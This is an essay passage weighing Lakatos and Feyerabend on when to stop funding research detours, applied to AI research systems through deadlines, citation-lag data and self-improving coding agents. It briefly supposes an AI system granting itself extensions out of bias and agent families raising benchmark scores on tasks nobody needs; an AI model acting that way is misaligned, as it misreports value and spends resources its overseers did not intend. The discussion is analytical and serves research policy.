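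Farrell (1998), in *Feyerabend's Epistemological Anarchism and Values-Based Rationality*, argues that Feyerabend meant the slogan as a reductio ad absurdum, which shows that an opponent's position has absurd consequences. If rationality means following the same rules at all times, then some of the best episodes in science were irrational. On Farrell's reading, Feyerabend rejected universal rules but still thought that people could make reasonable judgements in a particular context, although the slogan is easy to misread as saying that no theory is better than any other. His argument would then give little support to someone who wants to excuse every detour, because a funder who judges that this caching study has gone on long enough isn't relying on a universal rule.

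### Appraisal without advice

Lakatos replied by separating appraisal from advice. A philosopher of science can judge how a programme has done so far, but should not tell scientists or funders what to do next. He added that supporters of a degenerating programme may carry on, provided they openly admit its failures, such as making no novel predictions or making ones that turned out to be wrong.

This fits badly with his earlier 1970 essay, where rejecting a programme involves more than appraising it. He explains in a footnote that to reject a programme "means the decision to cease working on it", and in the main text he insists on the determination to eliminate some programmes under objectively defined conditions.

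The reply's rule of honesty turns "this programme is doing well" into a claim that the programme's record can contradict, so a supporter who follows the rule can't use the promise of future success to hide ten barren years. In that respect the position is clearly different from "anything goes". But the supporter can admit every failure and still continue for ever, so the funder learns how the programme has done but not whether to pay for another year.

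To base a decision on an appraisal, the funder also has to assume that past performance is some evidence of future performance. Lakatos urged Popper to accept a similar assumption, a "whiff of 'inductivism'", to explain why theories that pass severe tests should be closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lakatos needs such a principle himself. A funder could get by with the weaker assumption that degenerating programmes later succeed less often than progressive ones. People could test this by counting cases, but Lakatos's histories are hand-picked and don't show how often either kind of programme succeeds.

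Alan Musgrave, a former student of Lakatos, took up the problem in *Method or Madness?* (1976), whose subtitle asks whether Lakatos's methodology can be rescued from epistemological anarchism. Any rescue needs advice weaker than "stop" and stronger than "do as you like". An obvious candidate is a rule for the whole scientific community, under which most people and money go to progressive programmes while a few researchers keep the degenerating ones alive. Such a rule has practical force, because budgets change when the appraisal of a programme changes. It also leaves room for a comeback like that of Prout's idea.

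If a community sets aside a fixed sum R for k degenerating programmes, each receives R/k on average. But the number of such programmes can keep growing, and eventually each share becomes too small to support any useful work. Somebody then has to choose which programmes to close, and Feyerabend can ask his question again. This would happen especially quickly with AI research systems, which can propose new directions at almost no cost. The rule still improves on Lakatos's reply because it requires a funder to reduce a failing programme's budget, but it doesn't specify when to reduce it to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Musgrave co-wrote, still describes Feyerabend's dilemma as an open problem for Lakatos's methodology.

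### A verdict that lasted thirteen years

One case from psychology shows how badly an appraisal can go wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, a follower of Lakatos, applied his methodology to research on differences in average IQ between groups. Environmentalists attributed these differences to upbringing and circumstances, and hereditarians to inheritance. With Lakatos's help and encouragement, Urbach concluded that the environmentalist programme was degenerating compared with the hereditarian one.

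In 1987 James Flynn reported very large differences in IQ scores between generations. The higher-scoring groups were the children or grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, so inheritance could not explain the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this Flynn effect put the supposedly degenerate programme in the lead, and calls Urbach's paper something of an own goal for Lakatos's methodology.

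The reversal supports Feyerabend's warning about advice, though it is consistent with the methodology, which always allowed for comebacks. A funder who had acted on Urbach's verdict in 1974 would have withdrawn money from the side that took the lead thirteen years later. Lakatos himself had helped to apply the standard, so the verdict was not an outsider's crude use of it.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. It shows that one verdict was a poor guide to the future, but not how often such verdicts are. Historians of science also have more reason to write about a programme that recovered than about one that ended. It is also unclear whether the discovery depended on continued funding for environmentalist research. A gap between generations shows that environments can change scores a great deal, but it doesn't by itself explain every difference between groups living at the same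 time.

### What carries over to detours

Lakatos's test of novel predictions is hard to apply to detours, because many involve no predictions. The people who bred images on Picbreeder were not testing a theory, and an AI system may build a useful tool, such as a faster cache, without predicting any new fact. Such work would count as degenerating from the start under Lakatos's test, whatever came of it later.

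A programme can also pass Lakatos's test and still be of no use to anyone. A system might keep improving its theory of how one machine stores data, with each version making new predictions that turn out to be true. Lakatos would call this progressive, because he was asking about the growth of knowledge. People who wanted the research to help with societal problems could still say it was not serving that goal.

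An AI system could satisfy the test too easily. Lakatos notes that, by his definitions, scientists could make a series of theories progressive just by adding unrelated hypotheses to a theory, so he also requires the theories in the series to be connected. He dismisses a string of disconnected successes as mere trial and error, and he suspects that statistical methods in the social sciences produce "phoney corroborations". The danger is greater for a system that can run thousands of small experiments. If it tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 50 will seem to be confirmed by chance.

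The 1968 criterion applies much better, since Lakatos designed it for work that makes no predictions. To use it, an observer asks whether the present problems are at least as interesting as the original one, and whether they would exist if the researchers had not created them. The observer can ask both questions about a system that studies caching, but an open-ended system may never have had an original problem. In that case, the observer has to compare its present questions with its earlier ones, or with what people want from it, and still needs someone other than the system to judge which are more interesting.

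Feyerabend's dilemma applies to AI research almost unchanged, because it doesn't depend on theories or predictions. It requires only a standard that people apply after the fact and the possibility of a late recovery, which every detour has. But its case against stopping depends on the assumption that a project is lost once people stop working on it. Prout's idea survived although chemists like Stas gave it up, and the decisive step came from people working on something else. If a funder stops an AI system's detour but keeps the code, data and notes, someone who knows the work exists can resume it when a use for it appears.

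## Does setting a deadline make the defence testable?

A deadline makes the promise of a payoff refutable, just as it turns a liveness property into a safety property. Let T be the time between the start of a detour and its payoff, and let T be infinite if no payoff ever comes. The promise without a date is that T is finite. The promise with a date is

T ≤ H

where H is the horizon, meaning the time or budget within which the detour must show a payoff. The promise fails if H passes without one.

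### Why the horizon has to come first

The deadline works only if the defender names it before the work starts. Someone who names H later can always pick a date that hasn't passed yet, and is then claiming only that

∃H : T ≤ H

In words, the claim is that the detour pays off within some horizon. This is true whenever T is finite, so it is the same as the undated promise.

A defender of the caching study also has to write down at the start what would count as a payoff and who will judge it. Otherwise, after twelve months without a payoff, the defender may be tempted to count a slightly faster cache on the system's own machine as one.

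Choosing H early also protects the detour. A funder who can stop the work at any time may lose patience after one bad month. A fixed horizon commits the funder to wait until H, when the defender has to stop. Some AI research systems, such as Du and Chung's Station, already include a period of commitment to a direction.

A testable promise can still be useless, since a defender could set the deadline H at 200 years without risking embarrassment. A missed deadline refutes only the claim about the date, because the detour may have been a slow stepping stone. The funder needs to know how often that happens. Let S(t) be the probability that a true stepping stone has not produced a useful result by time t. A funder who stops every detour that has produced no useful result by H will stop a share S(H) of the true stepping stones. A longer H reduces that share, but the funder then spends more on detours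 that never produce a useful result.

### Silence as evidence

The same function shows what a funder can learn from silence when nobody has set a deadline. Suppose the funder initially gives the detour a probability p of being a stepping stone. If it is one, the chance of seeing no payoff by time t is S(t). If it isn't, the funder is certain to see none. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a detour still silent at t is a stepping stone is

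b(t) = pS(t) / (1 − p + pS(t))

Once enough time has passed for some stepping stones to pay off, S(t) is below 1 and b(t) is below p. The lack of a payoff is therefore evidence against the promise, even without a deadline. This doesn't make the promise falsifiable in Popper's sense, because b(t) reaches zero only if S(t) does.

The strength of this evidence depends on how long stepping stones usually take to prove useful. Two invented patterns of lags, both with p = 0.2, illustrate this. In the exponential pattern, S(t) = e^(−t/5). The mean lag is 5 months, and a stepping stone that hasn't yet proved useful has the same chance of doing so in the next month however old it is. In the long-tailed pattern, S(t) = 5/(5 + t). This falls at the same rate at first but then more slowly, so one stepping stone in ten still hasn't proved useful after 45 months. If a detour hasn't proved useful by month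 t, its chance of doing so in the following month is b(t) × (1 − S(t+1)/S(t)).

| Months of silence | Belief, exponential lags | Belief, long-tailed lags | Chance of payoff next month, exponential | Chance of payoff next month, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1 in 28 | 1 in 30 |
| 5 | 8.4% | 11.1% | 1 in 65 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 7.7% | 1 in 169 | 1 in 208 |
| 45 | 0.003% | 2.4% | 1 in 179,000 | 1 in 2,100 |

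The last two columns show the cost of Feyerabend's "a little longer". If every month of work costs the same, a funder who continues after ten silent months pays six or seven times as much for each expected payoff as at the start. How low a funder's belief should fall before they stop depends on the value of the payoff and on what else the money could fund.

The long tail helps the defender less than it seems to. After ten months without a payoff, belief is more than twice as high as with exponential lags, but a payoff in the next month is less likely, because the remaining payoffs are spread over many years. A funder who then paid for another 35 months would have only a 5.4 per cent chance of seeing a payoff.

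A defender might stretch S instead of H by claiming that work on caching always takes decades. But S describes a whole class of detours, so others can check it against the lags of similar work. A slow S also weakens the case for the detour from the start, because it makes early results unlikely.

### Evidence on late recognition

The best data on long lags come from "sleeping beauties", papers that scientists ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara and colleagues looked for them among more than 22 million papers published over more than a century, each cited at least once.

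Earlier researchers had used fixed rules for how long a paper must sleep. Ke and colleagues instead compared each paper with a straight line. Let cₜ be the number of citations that a paper receives in year t after publication, and tₘ the year in which this number peaks. The line ℓ runs from the paper's citations in year 0 to its citations in year tₘ, so it shows what steady growth would have looked like. The beauty coefficient is

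B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = tₘ

A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0, and one that almost nobody cites for decades before a large burst of citations can score in the thousands.

The scores formed a continuum, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many of the top papers woke more than 50 years after publication. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points woke in 2002, and Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics woke in 1994.

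B combines the length of the sleep with the size of the burst, so its distribution is not a distribution of lags. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) provides more direct evidence. It summarises van Raan's earlier finding that the probability of waking from a deep sleep falls as a power law with the length of the sleep. The tail of 5/(5 + t) is also a power law, so the long-tailed pattern is probably closer to the truth for papers than the exponential one.

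This seems to favour the defender, because any practical deadline will miss some valuable late payoffs. But it is poor evidence for continuing to fund a detour that has shown no results. Pearson had already finished his paper, and keeping it cost almost nothing during the century in which it was rarely cited. Most papers also have much less hopeful citation histories. Ke and colleagues found that, among papers with a positive B in the larger of their two datasets, yearly citations had already fallen below half their peak in about 86 per cent of cases.

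A late burst of citations doesn't always mean a late payoff either. By this measure, citations to Eugene Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index took almost 50 years to take off, but the index that grew out of it was in use long before then. The delay also depends on the kind of payoff. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two beauty coefficients for 852,919 papers, one based on citations in other papers and one on citations in patents, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between them. Inventors may take an interest in a result well before scientists do, so a funder can't estimate S without first deciding what counts as a payoff.

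Short horizons especially disadvantage unusual work. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) studied 661,643 papers from 2001. It called a paper novel if its references paired two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs further apart. About 11 per cent of the papers were novel; those in the top 1 per cent of their field on this measure were called highly novel, and the rest moderately novel.

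Wang and colleagues found that, after 15 years, highly novel papers had 57 per cent higher odds than non-novel ones of being among the most-cited 1 per cent in their field. But when they counted citations over less than three years, the highly novel papers were less likely than non-novel ones to be in that group, and they had a significant lead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain one. Someone who compared the highly novel and non-novel papers after two years would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

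This doesn't mean that every novel detour deserves 15 years. Odds that are 57 per cent higher raise a paper's chance of reaching the top 1 per cent from about 10 in 1,000 to about 16 in 1,000. Highly novel papers also had 15 per cent higher odds of landing in the least-cited tenth rather than the middle of the range. Wang and colleagues counted a new pairing only if another paper reused it within three years, which leaves out novelties that nobody took up. They tested how much their main results depended on this rule, but a detour that looks irrelevant to everyone may well resemble the novelties they left out.

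### Patience with researchers and with projects

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, used a mathematical model to work out how an employer should treat someone who tries new methods. The work lasts for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. A conventional method succeeds with a known probability p₁. A new method succeeds with an unknown probability p₂. Its expected value is lower than p₁ at first, but one success would raise it above p₁:

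E[p₂] < p₁ < q, where q = E[p₂ | success]

Exploring, in this model, means trying the new method first, keeping it after a success and going back to the conventional method after a failure. This does at least as well as using the conventional method twice if

E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁(q − p₁) / (1 + q − p₁)

Suppose the conventional method works half the time and a success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of working to 70 per cent. The new method is then worth trying if its initial chance is at least about 42 per cent. The worker can accept a chance of success up to about 8 points lower in the first period in return for the information.

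Manso then assumes that the employer can't observe which method the worker uses, or whether the worker is working at all. The best contract for exploration pays nothing for an early success and sometimes pays for an early failure. The main reward comes after two successes in a row, and a failure in the second period earns nothing for that period. A series of short contracts can't reproduce this arrangement, and if the new method is burdensome enough for the worker, they can't motivate exploration at all.

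The employer is patient with the worker, but the worker drops the new method after a single failure, so this result does not by itself support tolerating detours. Manso also shows that an employer may do well to keep a worker who would be cheaper to dismiss, but that worker spends the second period on the conventional method. With more periods, a longer trial could be worthwhile because there would be more time to use what the worker learns, though the value of exploring would still depend on being able to stop.

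*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American organisation that tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI usually appoints scientists for five years, renews most of them at least once and lets them change projects. The standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project, and NIH is much less forgiving of failure at renewal.

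Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists appointed by HHMI between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, weighted to resemble the HHMI scientists before their appointment. They estimate that an HHMI appointment led to 39 per cent more papers and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. The HHMI scientists also had more failures, with 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier paper. The two groups' output was about the same for three years and began to diverge only after four or five.

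A review after three years would have been too early to show the benefit, but HHMI did not wait indefinitely. It ended 15.5 per cent of appointments after the first term and 28.3 per cent of the remaining ones after the second. A scientist's achievements during the term predicted renewal at the second review but not at the first. HHMI funded people rather than projects, so scientists could also abandon a failing project without losing their funding.

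Azoulay and colleagues couldn't assign scientists to funders at random, so HHMI may have picked people who would have done more adventurous work anyway. The HHMI scientists also had more money, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than the others. They received better feedback too, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a long horizon from the effects of the money and feedback.

An AI research system has no salary or career to protect, so Manso's findings about pay don't apply to it directly. They may still be relevant if developers train or select systems by the results they produce. A developer who rewards quick successes could end up with a system that chooses safe questions, much as Manso's worker would under short contracts.

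### Arbitrary cut-offs and extended deadlines

Feyerabend would say that any H is still arbitrary, and the data on lags give him some support. Ke and colleagues found no natural dividing line. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020), which applies a version of the beauty coefficient to pairs of papers, points out that the user still has to choose a threshold. A similar choice, how far back to look, mattered in Hindsight and TRACES, two 1960s American studies of the research behind later inventions.

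A funder can give reasons for choosing one rough length over another, even though no calculation will show that twelve months is right and thirteen is wrong. Suppose the funder is willing to stop one true stepping stone in ten. In the earlier example, S(t) falls to 10 per cent after about 11.5 months with exponential lags and after 45 months with long-tailed ones. A horizon of two months is then too short under either pattern, and one of twenty years is far longer than necessary. Feyerabend's question is persuasive because one extra month makes so little difference, but a funder who grants an extra month 35 times has paid for almost three more years of work.

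A more practical worry is that people extend their deadlines. An extension is a new promise, and the funder should judge it by the current belief, not the original one. If lags are long-tailed, that belief has fallen from 20 per cent to 7.7 after ten silent months. Lakatos's rule that supporters must admit a programme's failures helps here, because a list of missed dates helps the funder judge how far to trust the next one.

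Repeated extensions can look reasonable when the time to payoff has a long tail. Suppose the probability that a stepping stone has still not paid off after t months is S(t) = 5/(5 + t). It then has an even chance of paying off within the next 5 + t months, which is a further 15 months after 10 and a further 50 after 45. A defender who keeps asking for about as long again may therefore be estimating the lag correctly, assuming that the detour is a stepping stone at all. Once the chance that it is not a stepping stone is included, the probability of a payoff is only 3.8 per cent during the 15-month extension and 1.2 per cent during the 50-month one.

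New evidence is a better reason for an extension. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a project on gene targeting in mammalian cells, as Azoulay and colleagues recount. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method could work, and NIH renewed his grant. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. The case shows how a short deadline can suit a project whose benefits are distant. By 1984, NIH needed to see only evidence that the method was feasible, not its eventual medical uses. Still, one success doesn't show that researchers should generally ignore reviewers.

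The funder can also limit the number of extensions in advance and let someone with no stake in continuing decide whether to grant them. Manso notes that venture capital fund managers have a reason to keep projects alive too long, because their pay works like an option on the projects' success. An AI system that decided on its own extensions might have a similar bias if people rewarded it for successful detours but didn't penalise it for the computing time it used.

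### Months, compute or experiments

Months may be the wrong unit for an AI research system's deadline, because the system can run a thousand experiments in one week and none in the next. Calendar time matters to people waiting for a result, but it is a poor measure of how thoroughly the system has explored a direction. Compute is a better measure of the resources used, and lets a funder compare a detour with other uses of the same machines. The funder has to specify the hardware, because an hour on a newer chip does more work. The number of experiments best reflects how many chances the detour has had to succeed, but a system can inflate it by splitting one experiment into twenty trivial ones.

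The choice should depend on what causes the delay. Some of the delay is the time the work itself takes, which more compute can shorten. The rest is the time until someone finds a use for the result, often in another field. Among the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, Ke and colleagues found that about 80 per cent had received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Thousands more experiments on vacuum tubes in 1910 would not necessarily have brought the computer much closer.

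A funder could therefore set two limits, one on the compute used for active work on the detour and a longer one on the calendar time allowed for a use to appear. Once active work ended, the funder would pay only to store the code, data and notes and keep them easy to find. A use that appeared before the second limit would still count in the detour's favour.

The funder can't use human data to decide how long either limit should be, because human lags include the time scientists take to publish, read each other's papers and accept unfamiliar ideas. AI systems that read each other's output might shorten all three delays. They might also produce papers faster than anyone can judge them, which would leave useful results unnoticed for longer. And a newer system may rediscover an old result so easily that nobody needs the original detour, which would then hardly count as a stepping stone.

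Researchers could instead record when each of a system's detours began and when, if ever, it led to a useful result. Their estimates of the delay would have to include detours that have not yet led to one, because averaging only the successes so far leaves out the slowest detours and makes the delay look too short.

Even a complete record is ambiguous if it covers only a short time. The share of detours that have proved useful by time t is p(1 − S(t)), where p is the share that are stepping stones and S(t) is the fraction of those that have not yet proved useful. If the result is 10 per cent after five months, it could mean that 20 per cent of detours are stepping stones and half of those have proved useful, or that 50 per cent are stepping stones and a fifth of those have. A detour that has not yet proved useful has an 11 per cent chance of being a stepping stone in the first case and a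 44 per cent chance in the second. Only a longer record can distinguish the two cases, and AI systems that write whole papers on their own questions have existed for only a few years. For now, a funder can do the calculation with both short-tailed and long-tailed distributions of delay and check whether the decision changes.

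## Can tracing descent show which detours paid off?

To learn how often detours pay off, a funder has to know which earlier work each valued result came from. A lineage is the chain of earlier works from which a result descends. Lineage accounting means recording descent in order to count which detours led to valued results and which did not. It takes five steps:

1. When the system begins a project, log the date, the earlier works it builds on (its parents) and whether it looks irrelevant to what people want.
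2. Ask people, not the system, to mark the results that they value.
3. Walk back from each valued result through its parents, their parents and so on, and mark every project on the way as an ancestor.
4. Test whether the result needed each off-topic ancestor.
5. Divide the number of detours that pass the test by the number of all detours begun, including the barren ones.

The conversion rate is the share of all detours begun that become stepping stones within the horizon H. In the notation used for deadlines, it is p(1 − S(H)).

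A claim about this rate is falsifiable. If a defender says that at least 5 per cent of the detours a system begins this year will become stepping stones within twelve months, a complete record can show whether they are wrong. The rate doesn't settle whether the caching study will become a stepping stone, but it does quantify the claim that a detour may become one.

### An example with 1,000 projects

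Suppose that an AI research system has run 1,000 projects, of which 300 looked off-topic when they began. People value six of its results, and four of the six have at least one off-topic ancestor. A defender could report that 67 per cent of the valued results came partly from detours. The count over all projects is less impressive:

| Projects | Begun | Led to a valued result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
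| Off-topic | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| On-topic | 700 | 35 | 5% |

The 67 per cent figure is correct but misleading, because it counts only the successes and leaves out the 291 unproductive detours. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that came through a selection. If the system had begun 30,000 off-topic projects and the same nine had been productive, four of the six results would still have an off-topic ancestor, but only 0.03 per cent of the detours would have been productive. A funder deciding whether to allow a detour needs to know what share of detours succeed, which the 67 per cent figure does not measure.

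The 67 per cent also depends on how long the lineages are. Let q be the share of projects that are off-topic and k the number of ancestors behind each result. If topic made no difference to which projects became ancestors, the chance that a result had at least one off-topic ancestor would be about

1 − (1 − q)^k

The six results have 44 ancestors between them, or about seven each if no two results share one. With q = 0.3 and k = 7, each result has a 92 per cent chance of having at least one off-topic ancestor by luck alone, so five or six of the six should have one. The observed number, four, is slightly lower. With 20 ancestors per result, the chance would be 99.9 per cent. The Skull on Picbreeder took 74 generations, so it would have been surprising if every one of its ancestors had looked like a skull.

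The gap between 3 and 5 per cent also needs careful interpretation. The last few projects before a valued result usually resemble it, so some on-topic projects count as ancestors only because they come late in the lineage. Nine successes is also a very small sample, and a funder would want a statistical test before relying on the difference.

### Ancestors that the result did not need

Some of the nine off-topic ancestors may be incidental rather than stepping stones. For example, a later project might have copied a plotting script from the caching study when any other plotting script would have worked.

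Researchers can separate necessary ancestors from incidental ones only by finding out what would have happened without each one. A deletion test removes the ancestor's contribution from the finished result and checks whether the result still works. A rerun test runs the system again without the detour and checks how soon the result appears, if at all.

A deletion test and a rerun can disagree. A deletion test shows only that the result in its present form relies on the ancestor, just as removing a wall may bring down a house that could have been built soundly without it. Whether the ancestor was a stepping stone depends on what would have happened without it, and testing that requires a rerun.

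### Harmful mutations in digital organisms

Evolutionary biologists have done both kinds of test on digital organisms. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida, a platform inspired by Tierra in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors. A program that can perform any of nine logic functions runs faster, and so copies itself faster. Each function multiplies the program's speed by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of NAND operations the function requires. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of bits and marks where they agree. It requires five NAND operations, so it multiplies speed by 32.

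The ancestor could perform none of these functions, but 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Avida records a full genealogy, so Lenski and colleagues could follow every step. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at step 111 of the line of descent, counting only generations in which a program differed from its parent. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect on it and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent, but two reduced it by more than half.

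One of these two mutations came at step 110 and destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome, yet the next mutation produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the step 110 mutation in the first program that performed EQU, it could no longer perform EQU.

They did the same for the other populations. In five of the 23, the step just before EQU had been harmful, and in three of those five, reversing it destroyed EQU. Someone who only traced descent would have credited all five harmful steps.

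Even the three that passed may not have been stepping stones in the full sense, because evolution might have found EQU another way. The routes to EQU varied from 51 to 721 steps, and no simpler function was present in every population just before EQU appeared. When Lenski and colleagues stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, not significantly below the original rate. But when they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it.

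The last result shows that the simpler functions were indispensable as a group, and people often cite results like it as evidence for stepping stones. But these functions were not detours. Each was rewarded as soon as it appeared, so selection preserved it. The harmful mutations are a better parallel to work that looks useless at the time.

In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) asked what would happen without harmful mutations. The method comes from Covert's 2010 dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*. The software tests each mutant before it enters the population. If the mutation is harmful, the software restores the parent's genome and mutates it again until it gets an acceptable mutant. Cancelling harmful mutations without replacing them lowers the overall mutation rate, which might slow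 evolution by itself. Replacing them avoids this but lets in more mutations of other kinds, including lethal ones. Covert therefore tried both methods, in five versions with 50 populations each, and in every version the populations ended with significantly lower fitness than unrestricted ones.

Covert also used reruns to test single mutations. He started some populations from a program with a harmful mutation and others from its parent, and banned further harmful mutations in both. He counted the mutation as a stepping stone if the populations that began with it typically ended up fitter, and as a fortunate accident otherwise. In one case, the harmful mutation had undone an earlier improvement to the program's copying routine. That improvement had brought a small gain in speed but made EQU difficult or impossible to evolve.

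In a blog post about the 2013 paper, Covert reports that 50 populations, each evolving for 45,000 generations, produced only 36 harmful mutations that later combined with another mutation to give a benefit and make further improvements possible. Only 11 of the 36 proved necessary for the population's continued evolution. Covert adds that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will later prove useful. This supports the third premise of the stepping-stone defence, at least for digital organisms.

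All 36 came from the lineages of the eventual winners, so they don't directly measure the conversion rate. Lenski's populations tried about 12 million genomes each. If Covert's tried a similar number, and if even a tenth of the genomes carried a new harmful mutation, then a rough guess is that about one harmful mutation in five million was a stepping stone. Allowing harmful mutations was still worthwhile because, as Covert explains, a genome with one usually lasts only a few generations before selection removes it.

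Evolution is therefore a poor model for a funder asked to be patient with one detour, because it starts an enormous number of detours and ends nearly all of them quickly. Even the overall benefit shrank or vanished when Covert and colleagues substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate.

The record of mutations shows how much the necessity test can matter, although mutations are not research projects. If the nine off-topic ancestors in the invented example passed the test at the rate of Lenski's harmful steps (3 in 5) or Covert's (11 in 36), between three and five of them would be stepping stones, and the conversion rate would be between 1 and 2 per cent instead of 3.

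### Self-improving coding agents

Some AI systems already use descent to decide which line of work to continue. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. An agent edits its own code to produce a child. The system tests the child on a benchmark, a set of programming tasks with automatic checks, and adds it to an archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

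An agent's chance of becoming the next parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. The chance never reaches zero, so that any path to improvement stays open "given sufficient compute". This is close to the stepping-stone defence in algorithmic form, because the system never permanently excludes a low-scoring agent. But a weak agent gets little computing time, and the experimenters ended each run after 80 new agents, so Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer doesn't arise once that budget has run out.

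The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system also did better than a version with no archive, which always built on its latest agent. This is good evidence for keeping old work available, which takes few resources, but weaker evidence for continuing to devote many resources to work that scores badly.

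Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher score is also better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends their system beyond coding, points out that the original system's progress depends on this being true. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that it often isn't true. An agent with a high score may have descendants that stop improving, while a mediocre agent may have descendants that become much better.

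Their system therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Let 𝒯 be the current tree of agents and a an agent in it. Let 𝒯_B be the tree when the budget B is used up, C(𝒯_B, a) the clade of a in that tree, and U(a′) the average share of benchmark tasks that an agent a′ solves. If the search finally picks the agent with the highest U, the clade metaproductivity of a is

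CMP(𝒯, a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with the maximum over all a′ in C(𝒯_B, a)

This is the expected score of the best agent in a's family by the time the budget runs out. Any payoff that would come later has no value in the formula.

Nobody can observe the future tree, so the system estimates CMP from tests it has already run. Let P be the number of tests that a and its descendants have passed so far, and F the number they have failed. The estimate is

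P / (P + F)

Suppose that agent A has passed 4 of 10 tests and its descendants 26 of 40, while agent B has passed 6 of 10 and its descendants 14 of 40. B did better on its own tests, but pooling each agent's results with its descendants' gives an estimate of 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. Unlike the misleading 67 per cent in the earlier example, these estimates include the failures, so an unsuccessful branch lowers the estimates of all its ancestors.

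The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to expand. It draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that the agent's test record makes plausible, then expands the agent with the highest draw, which isn't always the one with the highest estimate. A family with few tests has a wide range, so the system still picks it occasionally. As the budget runs down, the ranges narrow and the search concentrates on families that have done well.

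In the 2026 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues checked how well an agent's own score had predicted the best average score among its descendants, and compared this with how well their own estimate did. They used completed runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of SICA, another self-improving coding agent. They left the branch with the best descendant out of the estimate so that it wouldn't already contain the answer. They measured prediction as a correlation, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

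| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Estimate from the clade, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

An agent's own score thus accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in what its descendants achieved, which fits the defender's view that present performance is a poor guide to later value. The clade's performance was a much better predictor. This counts against the idea that a funder can only wait and hope, because even early descendants' results help predict those of later ones.

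The advantage of the clade estimate is less certain than it looks in the table. The correlations there give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without the weights, the three correlations for SWE-bench Verified are fairly close, at 0.406, 0.444 and 0.512, although the clade estimate's correlation for Polyglot rises to 0.873. Each method also grew its own tree, so the predictors were not tested on the same agents.

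The gain in final performance was also modest. After 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7 per cent of the 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though some of that reduction came from running tests and edits in parallel. Cambridge MLSys' *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a later system that uses the same score to credit edits that don't immediately improve benchmark results.

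A clade score doesn't separate necessary from incidental ancestors. The first agent is an ancestor of all the others, so it shares the credit for everything, and a useless edit between two good ones gets credit for whatever follows. This does little harm when the score is used to choose where to search next, but it would be a serious fault in a count of how many detours were worth starting.

A system can also use descent to decide which changes to undo. Wang and colleagues describe the success-story algorithm, a method from the 1990s in which a system reviews its changes to itself at checkpoints. It reverses those that were not followed by a higher long-term rate of reward, even if they might have led to one later.

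### Benchmark success is not relevance

These coding systems can score thousands of attempts without human help because every task comes with automatic tests. The tests measure success on the benchmark, not relevance to people, so a family of agents could keep raising its clade score by improving at tasks that nobody needs done. A research system that sets its own questions usually has no such tests, so people have to decide which results are valuable before anyone can trace descent from them.

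The benchmark is also unreliable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed in September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

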